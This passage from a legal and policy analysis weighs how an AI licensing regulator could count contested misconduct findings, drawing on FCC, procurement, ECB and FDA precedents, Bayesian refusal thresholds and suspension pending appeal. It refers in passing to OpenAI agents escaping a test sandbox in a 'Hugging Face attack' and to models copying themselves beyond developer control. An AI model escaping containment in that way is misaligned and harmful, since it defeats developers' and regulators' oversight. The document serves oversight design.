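- *Authority*: Congress had specified in the labour laws who may find a violation and what the penalty is. Where it allowed agencies to bar contractors, it required a full hearing and a final decision first.
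- *Free speech*: the order made companies publish accusations against themselves that might prove false.
- *Due process*: a company could lose work over a finding before it had a hearing on it.
- *Reasoned decision-making*: officials without training in labour law could not properly review such findings in three days.

The ruling was preliminary, so Crone decided only that the challengers were likely to win. In March 2017 Congress repealed the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars agencies from reissuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. President Trump signed the repeal and revoked Obama's order, so the courts never settled whether the government may count contested findings against contractors.

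An AI licensing law could avoid some of these problems. If Congress expressly allowed the regulator to consider contested findings, the authority objection would largely disappear. Confidential reports that describe an accusation as an accusation would weaken the speech objection. The due process objection would remain, because a statute cannot remove a constitutional right to be heard.

A state that licensed developers would find it harder to establish its authority to count violations. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred repeat violators of federal labour law from state contracts. Courts had already enforced the orders against those violators, but federal law did not allow the state to add its own penalty. If Congress gave a federal agency exclusive power to punish AI safety violations, a state might be unable to count even final findings.

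### Public purchasing: the *Meca* judgment

In 2017 the city of Naples ended a school catering contract early after pupils and staff got food poisoning. Tests found coliform bacteria in the food. The caterer, Sirio, sued over the termination and bid for the next school year's contract, disclosing the termination and the lawsuit. The city let it compete and awarded it the contract in November 2017.

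Italian law let buyers exclude a supplier over an early termination only if that termination "has not been challenged in court" or a court had upheld it. Naples and Sirio both argued that the pending lawsuit therefore prevented the city from assessing Sirio's reliability. Meca, the competitor that had taken over the previous year's contract, argued that the city should have assessed this itself.

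In *Meca Srl v Comune di Napoli* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the Italian rule, which let a supplier block a buyer's assessment of its misconduct simply by suing. Under the EU's procurement directive, a buyer may exclude a supplier if the buyer "can demonstrate by appropriate means" that the supplier committed grave professional misconduct. The court reasoned that the directive gives this assessment to the buyer alone and lets the buyer make it at any time in the procedure. The Italian rule also discouraged suppliers from fixing what had gone wrong, although the directive lets them avoid exclusion by showing that they have done so.

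The judgment allowed Naples to consider the poisoning despite the lawsuit, but it did not require the city to exclude Sirio. A buyer must still act proportionately, and minor irregularities justify exclusion only in exceptional cases.

A fair objection is that the city would be judging its own dispute. Naples had terminated the contract, so later finding Sirio reliable might weaken the city's defence in the lawsuit. Under the directive's preamble, buyers are responsible for the consequences of a mistaken decision. This partly answers the objection because it gives buyers a reason to be careful, though it does not make them neutral.

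The judgment also came too late to affect the contract, because it dates from June 2019, a year after the school year that Sirio had been hired to cater for.

### Banking: weighing a pending case by its stage

The European Central Bank (ECB) must approve the board members of the euro area's largest banks, and its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) sets out how it judges them. The guide acknowledges the presumption of innocence in criminal cases but adds that "the very fact that an individual is being prosecuted is relevant to propriety". A candidate lacks the necessary good repute if their conduct raises "any material doubt" about their ability to ensure sound management.

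The ECB treats information as more reliable the further a case has advanced. It also gives more weight to allegations that relate closely to the job, so a securities case counts for more than an unrelated dispute. It can take account of facts that another authority has sufficiently established, even if that authority has not yet decided the case or an appeal is pending. If there may still be doubts, the ECB looks at the person's own involvement, other cases against them, their openness and later conduct, and the time since the events. A single minor administrative finding normally does not raise a material doubt.

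This approach also applies to sitting board members. Under the 2021 guide, a pending case can trigger a reassessment if the facts are well enough established, and the ECB can remove the person in extreme cases, according to Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers*. A milder measure is to require reporting on pending legal proceedings, which the law firm Chetcuti Cauchi Advocates lists among the most common obligations that the ECB attaches to an approval.

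The ECB justifies early action by describing its assessment as preventive and distinct from proceedings that establish an offence. Critics can reply that a candidate who loses a board seat over an unproven charge suffers much the same harm as one who loses it after a conviction. The ECB's guide adds to this problem because it treats reputation as either good or bad and does not apply proportionality to it. The ECB therefore has to make a yes-or-no decision about the person, even though it weighs the evidence by degrees.

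The danger is clearest when a regulator relies on an indictment. *Pilatus Bank and Pilatus Holding v ECB* (2022) concerned a bank that lost its licence after US prosecutors indicted its main shareholder. The prosecution later collapsed. The issues in court included the presumption of innocence and the shareholder's reputation in the market. An accusation can ruin the market's confidence in someone even if it is false, so a regulator that treats the lost confidence as further evidence counts the accusation twice.

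The guide is not binding law. In June 2026 the ECB announced the results of a review of its supervisory publications. Mondaq's *ECB-SSM Redraws The Boundary Between Prudential Rules And Supervisory Expectations* reports that departures from ECB guidance should no longer automatically trigger supervisory action, and that supervisors should base any concern on the law and the particular bank's risks.

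### The four regimes compared

| Regime | What counts | Who judges the underlying facts | Chance to answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC character policy | Breaches of FCC rules; other misconduct generally only after a ruling, unless it shocks the conscience | The FCC for its own rules; otherwise a court or another agency | In the original case, then at an FCC hearing | Refusal, revocation or a conditional grant |
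| Fair Pay order | Agency findings, arbitral awards and civil judgments from the past three years, final or not | The body that made the finding; a contracting officer then weighs it | Mitigating evidence, but no right to a hearing first | Possible loss of the contract, or an agreement to improve; blocked before it took effect |
| *Meca* | Misconduct or serious failures under earlier contracts, even during a lawsuit | The public buyer | Evidence of repairs; written reasons if the buyer finds them insufficient | Possible exclusion, normally for up to three years from the event |
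| ECB guide | Pending and concluded cases, weighed by stage, type and evidence | Mainly the authority handling the case; the ECB makes its own assessment of suitability | The candidate's own account and possibly an interview | Approval, approval with conditions or duties, refusal, or removal in extreme cases |

A regulator would treat California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack differently under each approach. A regulator following the FCC would generally wait for the court's decision before counting the state's claims, but could act at once if OpenAI misled the regulator itself. Under a rule like the Fair Pay order, OpenAI might have to disclose the state's complaint as a violation. A regulator following *Meca* would examine the evidence and reach its own view. One following the ECB could rely now on what OpenAI admits, and give the disputed claim of foreseeability more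 weight as the case advanced.

### Does early counting punish without trial?

Crone's order gives the example of Gate Guard, a company that the Labor Department investigated for wage violations. Five years later, a court found that the government had behaved oppressively and ordered it to pay the company's legal fees. Officials had shredded notes from the investigation, inflated the damages by about $4 million and continued the case despite overwhelming evidence against it. Under the Fair Pay order, a company in Gate Guard's position would have had to report itself as a violator while it was still fighting the case.

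Most agency findings hold up better than that. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law on unions and collective bargaining, won 88% of its cases before its own judges and board members in 2015. Appeals courts enforced at least part of 80% of the board decisions that reached them. If companies had appealed every decision and the same rates applied, about 70% of the complaints would have survived. Complaints are therefore reliable enough to justify an inquiry, but a regulator that treated every one as proven would be wrong in up to three cases out of ten.

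Waiting for a court would not correct the errors in most cases, because most never reach court. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law, finds reasonable cause to suspect discrimination more than 3,000 times a year but litigates only about 150 cases. Crone cited these numbers to show how far such findings are from proof. By the same numbers, a regulator that counted only court judgments would ignore about 95% of the findings, including many that are correct.

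The objection about punishment is strongest when nobody has heard the company's side. Crone went further, writing that contracting decisions should not consider non-final findings by a single official. But her concerns about untrained officials and three-day reviews would not apply to a regulator that examined the evidence itself and gave the developer time to respond. That process would resemble a trial, although with fewer safeguards than a court offers.

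A regulator cannot answer the objection just by calling a measure preventive. In the Brody case, the mine-safety tribunal distinguished punishing past violations from restricting a present danger, and that distinction depends on what the measure does. A three-year ban from all business over an attack that has ended is a punishment, even if the regulator calls it preventive, and it needs much firmer proof.

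### How much time can a lawsuit buy?

The argument from delay is strong when filing a lawsuit automatically stops a finding from counting. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a month from a licensed model, and a lawsuit would take two years and cost $10 million. If the regulator had to ignore the finding for those two years, the developer could keep $1.2 billion in earnings that it might otherwise lose, so suing would be worthwhile even if the developer were certain to lose the case.

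In some regimes, a finding can expire before it becomes final. The EU directive normally limits exclusion for misconduct of Sirio's kind to three years from the event. Under the Italian rule, a supplier whose lawsuit lasted longer than that might never have faced an assessment. A regulator that waits for appeals should therefore at least pause the time limit while they are pending, so that an old finding can still count when it becomes final.

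Sirio may have sued because it honestly believed the termination was wrong. The judges in *Meca* did not need to find bad faith, because an honest lawsuit blocked the assessment just as effectively. Their reasoning supports letting an assessment go ahead despite a lawsuit, but it doesn't establish that the contested finding should count in full. A regulator would also be wrong to ignore the developer's arguments.

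The FCC's rule limits delay better than a rule that counts only final decisions, because appealing a loss at trial does not necessarily stop the finding from counting. A company can still prolong the trial, or settle to avoid a ruling. Settlement is probably the larger loophole for frontier developers, which can afford to pay. A licensing law should let the regulator examine the facts behind a settlement without treating the settlement as an admission.

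### What suits a market with a handful of developers

The *Meca* approach fits frontier AI well, because a regulator with only a few developers to supervise can examine each contested finding itself. The Fair Pay order failed partly because it required contracting officers to do this quickly for thousands of companies. An AI regulator could employ specialists and spend weeks on one file. But it should separate the staff who investigate a developer from those who decide on its licence. Otherwise, officials could end up defending their own earlier findings, as Naples would have done.

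The ECB's practice of using established facts before a case ends also applies to AI licensing. It works best if the regulator states which facts it relies on and leaves the rest undecided. The FCC's practice of ruling on false statements itself, without waiting for another authority, is equally useful.

Sikes's argument for strictness does not apply to frontier AI. He could turn away doubtful broadcasters because plenty of others wanted the licences, and Naples already had another caterer that could feed its schools. If one of five frontier developers lost its licence, the other four would face less competition, and customers who had built products on its models would have to rebuild them. These harms are a reason to prefer narrow restrictions over exclusion. But a regulator might also excuse a developer because too many people depend on it, which would give the largest companies the most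 protection.

Both the KAZA-TV dispute and *Meca* began with a competitor's objection. An AI regulator should accept such complaints, as it would a rival's red-team report, but check the evidence itself.

Under the directive's provision for corrective measures, a supplier that wants to avoid exclusion must show that it has paid or promised compensation for any damage, helped investigators clarify the facts and taken steps to prevent a repeat. A developer still contesting liability may refuse to pay because a court could treat the payment as an admission of fault. An AI licensing law should therefore modify the provision to let developers compensate victims and make repairs without admitting fault, and bar the use of either as evidence against them in the pending case.

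## Presumptions of unfitness and the burden of proof

A regulator can examine a contested finding itself, as the EU's highest court allowed Naples to do, and still not know whether the developer is fit. A *presumption of unfitness* is a rule, set in advance, that resolves this doubt against the developer. Once the regulator shows a specified fact, it treats the developer as unfit unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

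### How a presumption works

Suppose an inspector finds that a developer gave the regulator altered test results. Under an automatic bar, the regulator must refuse the licence whatever the developer says. Under a presumption, the regulator refuses the licence unless the developer shows, for instance, that one employee acted alone and that an outside auditor found the other results sound. If the law treats the alteration as ordinary evidence, the regulator weighs it with everything else and still has to prove unfitness.

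If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer therefore loses when the alteration creates a presumption of unfitness, but wins when it only counts as evidence of unfitness. This assumes a strong presumption, under which the developer must persuade the regulator that it is fit. Under a weaker presumption, the developer only has to produce some credible evidence of fitness, and the regulator must then prove unfitness as before. A licensing law should specify which kind it means, because a frontier developer can nearly always produce enough evidence to rebut the weaker one.

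A presumption of unfitness matters less for new applicants than it might seem, because they usually carry the burden of proof anyway. In *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court described a process in which an applicant to the bar first offers enough evidence of good character to make an initial case, and the bar's committee may answer with evidence of bad character. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the state may refuse admission. A presumption matters more at renewal and suspension, when the regulator would otherwise usually have to justify taking the licence away.

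A deadline can also shift the burden of proof to the regulator. Salvador's *Certified Safe* recounts how a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject the drug. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster. If a regulator must grant a licence whenever it runs out of time, doubt favours the developer, even if the statute says the developer must prove its case.

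### When refusal is the smaller mistake

The regulator can make two mistakes. Let *H* be the cost of licensing an unfit developer, *C* the cost of refusing a fit one, and *p* the probability that this developer is unfit. Granting the licence has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Refusal is the cheaper choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

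*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

A regulator can wrongly license an unfit developer, with expected harm *H*, or wrongly refuse a fit one, at cost *C*. If *H* equals *C*, the regulator should refuse only when the developer is more likely than not to be unfit. If *H* is four times *C*, it should refuse when the probability of unfitness exceeds 20%. *H* is an average over possible outcomes, so a 1% chance that an unfit developer causes $100 billion in damage gives an *H* of $1 billion. That is four times *C* if a wrongful refusal would cost the developer and its customers $250 million.

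Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers are unfit, so the regulator starts with *p* at 10%. Suppose also that a certain kind of finding turns up for 80% of unfit developers and 20% of fit ones. It will then turn up for 80 unfit developers and 180 fit ones, so a developer with such a finding has an 80 in 260 chance of being unfit, which raises *p* to about 31%. At that probability, refusal is justified if *H* is more than 2.25 times *C*. It is therefore justified if *H* is four times *C*, but not if the two are equal.

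The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody can measure for an industry with only a handful of companies. The same finding raises a starting probability of 5% to 17%, and one of 20% to 50%. If *H* is four times *C*, a regulator that starts at 5% should grant the licence, while one that starts at 10% should refuse it on the same evidence. A regulator that relies on such a calculation should publish its assumptions and check whether a plausible change in them would reverse the decision.

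The formula also justifies too many refusals when the feared harm is enormous. If *H* is 100 times *C*, the threshold is about 1%, and a regulator whose starting estimate is 10% would refuse every applicant before looking at any findings. The dispute is then about whether anyone should do the work, and a contested finding against one developer has little bearing on it.

### What a conditional licence changes

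The formula assumes that the regulator must either grant or refuse. Suppose it can also impose conditions that prevent three quarters of the harm an unfit developer would do, and that cost a fit developer and its customers a fifth of what a refusal would. For the developer with a 31% chance of being unfit, the expected costs are:

| Decision | If *H* is four times *C* | If *H* equals *C* |
|---|---|---|
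| Full licence | 1.23 × *C* | 0.31 × *C* |
| Refusal | 0.69 × *C* | 0.69 × *C* |
| Conditional licence | 0.45 × *C* | 0.22 × *C* |

Two officials who would have split between refusing and granting because they disagree about how bad the harm would be can now agree on the conditional licence. If *H* is four times *C*, the conditional licence is the best choice for any probability of unfitness between about 6% and 44%.

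A conditional licence is better than refusal only if its conditions prevent enough of the harm. If they prevent only half of it and *H* is four times *C*, the conditional licence carries a loss of 0.75 × *C*, and refusal is again the better choice. A condition that relies on a developer's own monitoring is a poor remedy when the contested finding is that this monitoring failed.

### Three findings from one test

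A finding that is four times as common among unfit developers as among fit ones multiplies the odds of unfitness by four. The regulator in the example starts with odds of 1 to 9. One finding raises them to 4 to 9, the 31% probability given above. Three independent findings raise them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%, which is enough to justify refusal even if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

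But suppose that all three findings are jailbreaks from a single test session, graded by one automated judge that raises false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged the first answer, it probably wrongly flagged the other two. In the extreme case, where an error in one means an error in all, the second and third findings add nothing and the probability stays at 31%. A regulator that treated the findings as independent would refuse a licence it should have granted.

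The same mistake can be harder to notice when the evidence is spread across several documents. A file on the Hugging Face attack might contain OpenAI's report, the report by METR and Redwood staff, and California's complaint. All three concern the same attack, and the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. For each new document, the regulator should ask how likely it would be to appear if the earlier ones were wrong.

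In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), New Mexico similarly argued that three facts about an applicant together justified excluding him even if none did alone. Its bar examiners had refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination because he had used false names in the 1930s, had a record of arrests, and had belonged to the Communist Party until 1940. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument and ruled that the state had denied him due process.

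The Court wrote that an arrest has "very little, if any, probative value" in showing misconduct, because it shows only that someone probably suspected the person. Police arrested Schware at least twice during a 1934 dock strike, when they were rounding up large numbers of strikers, and released him without charge. In 1940 prosecutors indicted him for recruiting volunteers for the Spanish Civil War, then dropped the case. An arrest in a mass round-up is about as likely for an innocent striker as for a guilty one, so it should hardly change the odds of guilt.

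The three facts also overlapped. Schware had used a false name partly to organise workers who might have distrusted a Jewish organiser, and he gave one to the police so that he would not be fired for striking. Much of the evidence against him came from his labour politics in the 1930s. The Court's stated reasons were the age of the facts and the strong evidence of good character from his professors, fellow students and rabbi, not this overlap.

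*Schware* rules out building a case from facts that individually prove almost nothing. It should not be read as a rule that weak evidence never adds up. Three independent findings, each twice as common among unfit developers as among fit ones, would raise a 10% probability of unfitness to 47%. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to an arrest is a subpoena or an open investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission's industry-wide probe resembles the round-up at the docks.

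### Whether contesting a finding counts against a developer

A developer's decision to contest a finding is evidence of unfitness only if unfit developers contest more often than fit ones. Officials may suspect that a developer is contesting because it has something to hide, but if every developer contests every finding, the decision to contest is no evidence of unfitness. If 95% of unfit developers and 90% of fit ones would contest, the contest raises the probability of unfitness in the example from 31% to 32%.

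Contesting a finding could even be evidence of fitness, since a developer that knows it is right has more reason to expect to win. If 90% of fit developers would contest but only 60% of unfit ones, a contest lowers the probability that the developer is unfit to 23%. The surge in mine operators' contests after the 2007 change in fines suggests that money also affects the decision to contest. A regulator that counted contests against developers would also push them to accept wrong findings.

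A regulator can learn from how a developer conducts its defence. If the developer submits false evidence, the regulator has a finding about its honesty that does not depend on the original dispute. Refusing to hand over evidence is harder to interpret, but *Konigsberg* offers a useful approach. Raphael Konigsberg would not tell California's bar committee whether he had been a Communist. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that his silence did not support a finding of bad character, but in 1961 it let the state refuse him admission because he had obstructed the investigation after the committee warned him of the consequences.

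An AI regulator could follow the same approach if a developer withheld the logs of a disputed test. It would warn the developer and then decline to decide the application until it received the logs, without concluding that they were damning. The Court required the questions to have a substantial bearing on the applicant's qualifications, but a regulator could easily stretch that limit.

### Safety cases put the burden on the developer from the start

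A presumption needs a trigger, but some industries require developers to prove safety without one. They use a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, operators may need a regulator to approve their safety case before they get a licence.

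Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside red-teamers. The safety case also states its scope, such as who can use the model, and the developer must write a new one if the model improves beyond a stated margin.

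A contested incident fits this structure because the regulator can ask which claim it undermines. An argument for letting OpenAI's agents attempt hacking tasks without safeguards would have depended on the claim that the agents could not escape the sandbox. The Hugging Face attack disproved that claim, whoever was to blame, so a regulator could withhold approval for more such tests until OpenAI had a better argument.

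The main danger is that the argument becomes "paper safety", Feakins and colleagues' term for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They criticise the AI version of the safety case for concentrating on release, when a developer tests a finished model and reports that it found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one step. They also argue that a safe organisation may matter more as systems become more capable. On this view, California's allegations about OpenAI's culture would be relevant to a safety case for the company's next model, once someone had tested the allegations.

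Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable models. This is a serious problem for any rule that puts the burden of proof on developers, because if no available evidence could satisfy the regulator, a rebuttable presumption of unfitness is in practice an automatic bar.

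### The FDA's policy on unreliable data

The FDA has applied something close to a presumption of unfitness since 1991. In 1988 a congressional committee began investigating corruption in the approval of generic drugs. Investigators found that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). The agency responded with a policy now called the Application Integrity Policy. Under this policy, when a company's wrongful acts raise a significant question about the reliability of its data, the FDA generally stops scientific review of the affected applications until it has resolved the question.

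The trigger covers more than fraud. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), which replies to comments, explains that "sloppiness and inadvertent errors" can also make data unreliable, so the agency need not find intent. The agency declined to promise a hearing before stopping a review, to wait for other authorities to finish their investigations, or to tie the trigger to an indictment or conviction.

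The FDA cited its own experience to justify looking beyond the application in which it had found a problem. Every company that had given FDA employees illegal gratuities had also submitted fraudulent data, and fraud in one application usually led investigators to problems in others. A presumption needs this kind of evidence because it links the trigger to the conclusion. But the evidence came from companies involved in a scandal, so it may exaggerate how often one false record means there are more.

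The staff procedures in the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* require a "pattern or practice" of wrongful conduct. A pattern needs more than one error or act, but a practice can consist of a single act, so the requirement is weaker than it appears. If a problem affects only one application, staff normally deal with it in the ordinary review, unless it reflects a wider failing such as incompetent or badly trained personnel. They may also continue reviewing a product that patients critically need or that has only one supplier.

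Before the FDA will resume its reviews, a company must commission an audit from a qualified outside consultant, carry out a corrective action plan, and remove the people involved from authority over matters the FDA regulates. The FDA then conducts its own inspection to check the consultant's findings. One commenter had told the agency of a case in which a consultant missed false statements.

Critics told the FDA in 1991 that refusing to review a company's applications effectively bans it, and that Congress had not given the agency power to ban anyone. The FDA answered that deferring review is not a sanction, since it can still approve the applications later. The dates in the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* support the critics. The four companies with both an entry and a removal date spent about 18 months, three and a half years, five years and ten years on the list. Some may have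 been slow to reform, but a frontier developer that releases a model every few months could not survive even 18 months without approvals.

The critics' fear of indiscriminate use has less support. Gibbs (2005), a lawyer writing in a medical device magazine, described the policy as "ensnaring" device companies for the misdeeds of drug makers. Six of the eleven companies still on the list do come under the FDA's device centre, but device approvals also depend on honest data, and the list records no additions after October 2011.

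### The case for a presumption

Developers know far more about their models than regulators do. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers also get the information earlier, and that some of it is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to report it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. If these assumptions are right, the developer is the party that can most easily resolve the doubt.

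The burden of proof also affects what evidence the regulator gets. If the regulator has to prove unfitness, missing logs help the developer. A presumption of unfitness gives a developer with a good explanation a strong reason to produce its logs, because missing logs would count against it. A developer that needed an outside report to keep its licence would probably also give investigators more than the six days they had at OpenAI.

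The irreversibility of some harms also supports a higher *H* and therefore a lower threshold for refusal. A regulator can grant next month the licence it refused today, but it cannot bring back people who died in an attack or recover a model that has copied itself beyond its developer's control. The argument is weaker, though it still holds, when refusal also does lasting damage, since a developer that misses six months in this market may never catch up.

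OpenAI has accepted a burden of this kind voluntarily. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what their developers intend. This makes it harder to argue that such a burden is unworkable. But OpenAI decided for itself when the evidence was sufficient, whereas a presumption would give that decision to a regulator.

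### The case against it

Most developers that trigger a presumption may be fit. In the worked example, 180 of the 260 developers with the finding (69%) were fit. Refusing the whole group can still be right, because licensing the 80 unfit developers would do so much harm. But refusal is a serious loss for the 180 fit developers, and it is acceptable only if they have a quick and realistic way to clear themselves.

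The two bar cases show how easily officials can turn a test of character into a test of politics. Both men had trouble gaining admission because of real or suspected links to the Communist Party. After failing to exclude Konigsberg directly, California excluded him for refusing to answer questions. An administration that disliked an AI company could likewise ask it a long list of intrusive questions and deny it a license if it refused to answer. If officials can also trigger the presumption of unfitness themselves, by opening an investigation or announcing a suspicion, the finding will reflect their preferences more than the company's fitness.

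A presumption can also protect established companies from competition. An outside audit costs roughly the same regardless of a developer's revenue, and a rival can file the complaint that starts the process. Buhl and colleagues consider the cost of safety cases bearable because frontier developers are few and well funded, but this is less likely to be true of future challengers than of the current leaders.

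Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Support from a leading company may increase the suspicion that such rules are an attempt to burden competitors. However, capability-based rules would mostly spare small developers with weaker models, and a presumption triggered by incidents would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else. The entrenchment objection is a good reason to help small applicants pay for audits, but a weaker reason to leave the burden of proof on the regulator in every case.

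### Which triggers could justify a presumption

A trigger should pass three tests. It must be common enough among unfit developers, and rare enough among fit ones, to raise the probability of unfitness above the threshold in a typical case. It must have a "rational connection" with fitness for the licensed activity, as the Court put it in *Schware*. And an outsider must be able to check it, so that officials cannot create a trigger by accusing someone.

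| Fact | How to treat it | What should rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated false or unreliable safety data in submissions | Presumption for every application that depends on such data | An independent audit of the original logs, and successful reruns of the decisive tests |
| A knowingly false statement to the regulator, or a failure to correct one | Presumption for decisions that rely on the developer's word | Proof that the responsible staff did not know, or new staff and outside checks on later reports |
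| The same containment failure after a claimed repair | Presumption limited to that type of test | Proof of a different cause, or a new repair that withstands independent attack |
| A single jailbreak, or a first incident that the developer reported promptly | Ordinary evidence | No formal rebuttal needed |
| A subpoena, open investigation or untested lawsuit | A reason to ask questions | No formal rebuttal needed |

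The second trigger is based on the Cruise case, where a misleading account of a collision counted more against the company's permits than the collision itself. The regulator should have to prove any trigger on the balance of probabilities, using evidence that the developer has seen. A presumption already gives the regulator the benefit of the doubt about fitness, so the regulator should not also get it when proving the trigger.

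Regulators should treat data from contractors separately. According to In Compliance Magazine, the FDA has warned device makers about laboratories that fabricate test results, and says it has no choice but to reject an entire application that contains them. A developer deceived by its outside evaluator should likewise have to replace the data. But the presumption of unfitness should apply only if the developer knew or should have known about the deception, which the FDA also considers when deciding how far to investigate.

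The quality of the rebuttal matters as much as the choice of trigger. If an independent audit would clear 90% of fit developers but only 30% of unfit ones, passing it lowers the probability of unfitness in the worked example from 31% to 13%, below the 20% threshold that applies when *H* is four times *C*. Clearance from a friendly consultant who would clear 90% of fit developers and 80% of unfit ones lowers it only to 28%, so the regulator should still refuse. The regulator should approve the auditor and the audit plan beforehand, and repeat part of the audit itself.

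A developer should also be able to rebut the presumption for one activity at a time. The FDA's procedures direct staff to lift a hold on all of a company's affected applications together. A similar rule for AI could keep a sound product off the market while the developer repairs an unrelated test environment. Once the developer submits its rebuttal, the regulator should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to accept it or give written reasons for rejecting it. If the regulator misses the deadline, the presumption should lapse and the regulator should have to prove unfitness in the ordinary way.

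## Licensing decisions while an appeal is pending

A developer that fails to persuade the regulator of its fitness can appeal, and the regulator must then decide what the developer may do until the appeal ends. Appeals often take years, so a temporary order can in effect settle the dispute. It can keep a safe model off the market until it is obsolete, or leave a dangerous one in use for its entire commercial life.

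### Who pays for delay

The regulator has five options during an appeal, and each gives somebody a reason to drag the case out.

| Decision during the appeal | Who bears the cost of delay | Who gains from a longer case |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the licence | The public, if the finding is right | The developer |
| Grant it with conditions | The developer, through lost business, and the public, through the remaining risk | The developer if the conditions cost it little, otherwise its rivals |
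| Defer the decision | A new applicant, which cannot start; at renewal, the public, if the old licence continues | Rivals of a new applicant; at renewal, the existing holder |
| Suspend the licence | The developer and its current customers | Rivals, and a regulator with weak evidence |
| Refuse the licence | The applicant and its future customers | Established developers, and a regulator with weak evidence |

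Deferring a licensing decision can favour established developers over newcomers. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies work, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely renewal application. An established developer can therefore keep operating during a delay that keeps a newcomer out.

A regulator that has suspended a licence can have its own reason to delay the appeal, since it already has the restriction it wanted and may never have to prove its case. If it grants a conditional licence instead, it may be tempted to impose harsh conditions to make the developer hurry, which would punish the developer for appealing. The conditions should depend on the hazard, and a deadline is a better way to speed up the case.

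### When US law allows suspension before a hearing

The US Constitution does not always require a hearing before the government takes something away. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let officials stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing, because he could have one afterwards. It told courts to weigh three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would reduce it;
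- the government's interest, including what those safeguards would cost.

In a dispute over a frontier model, the private and public interests will usually both be large, so the decision may depend on the risk of a mistake. If a second laboratory could rerun a disputed jailbreak test in a week, the regulator has a quick way to avoid an error and little excuse for skipping it. A rerun is much less useful when the developer admits the failure.

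The closest precedent on licences is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). In June 1976 a horse trained by John Barchi came second in a New York harness race, and its urine then tested positive for a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim. Under state rules, a trainer whose horse tested positive was presumed to have drugged it or negligently failed to protect it. Barchi's 15-day suspension began 16 days after officials told him the result.

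The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend the trainer before a hearing if it had probable cause, and that its testing official's word was enough to establish probable cause, although it was "untested and not beyond error". But the state still had to provide a prompt hearing afterwards. New York's statute set no deadline for that hearing and gave officials another 30 days to decide, so a trainer could easily serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. Justice William Brennan, writing for four members of the Court, wanted the full hearing held before the suspension or immediately after it began, while the trainer could still avoid the harm.

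In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Court let Massachusetts suspend a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The police officer had normally seen the refusal, and the driver could get a hearing on the day he surrendered his licence. An AI developer's refusal to hand over test logs is similarly easy to establish. The cause of a sandbox escape is much harder to establish, so an official's report about the cause should carry less weight.

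The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The corporation, which insures bank deposits, had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court unanimously upheld this 90-day limit. It reasoned that the grand jury had already found probable cause, that the indictment had damaged his reputation, and that he too had an interest in a careful decision. The Court cited *Mallen* in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997) when it let a state suspend a tenured employee without pay before any hearing.

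An AI regulator should not treat 90 days as a safe standard. No grand jury has reviewed the findings in a red-team report. A suspension may also be the first public sign of a problem with the model, in which case it adds more damage to the developer's reputation than Mallen's suspension added to his, because his indictment was already public.

If a regulator imposes a suspension without offering a prompt hearing, a court may block it. In 2021 the New York Racing Association barred the horse trainer Bob Baffert from its tracks without a hearing. A federal court blocked the suspension about a month after he sued (*Baffert v. New York Racing Association*, 2021), so the ban no longer protected the public, whether or not the association was right about him.

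Statutes can require more than the Constitution does. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend the licence. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases in which public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A federal AI regulator would probably rely on the safety exception often, so Congress should define what counts as an urgent AI hazard.

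### Asking a court to suspend the decision

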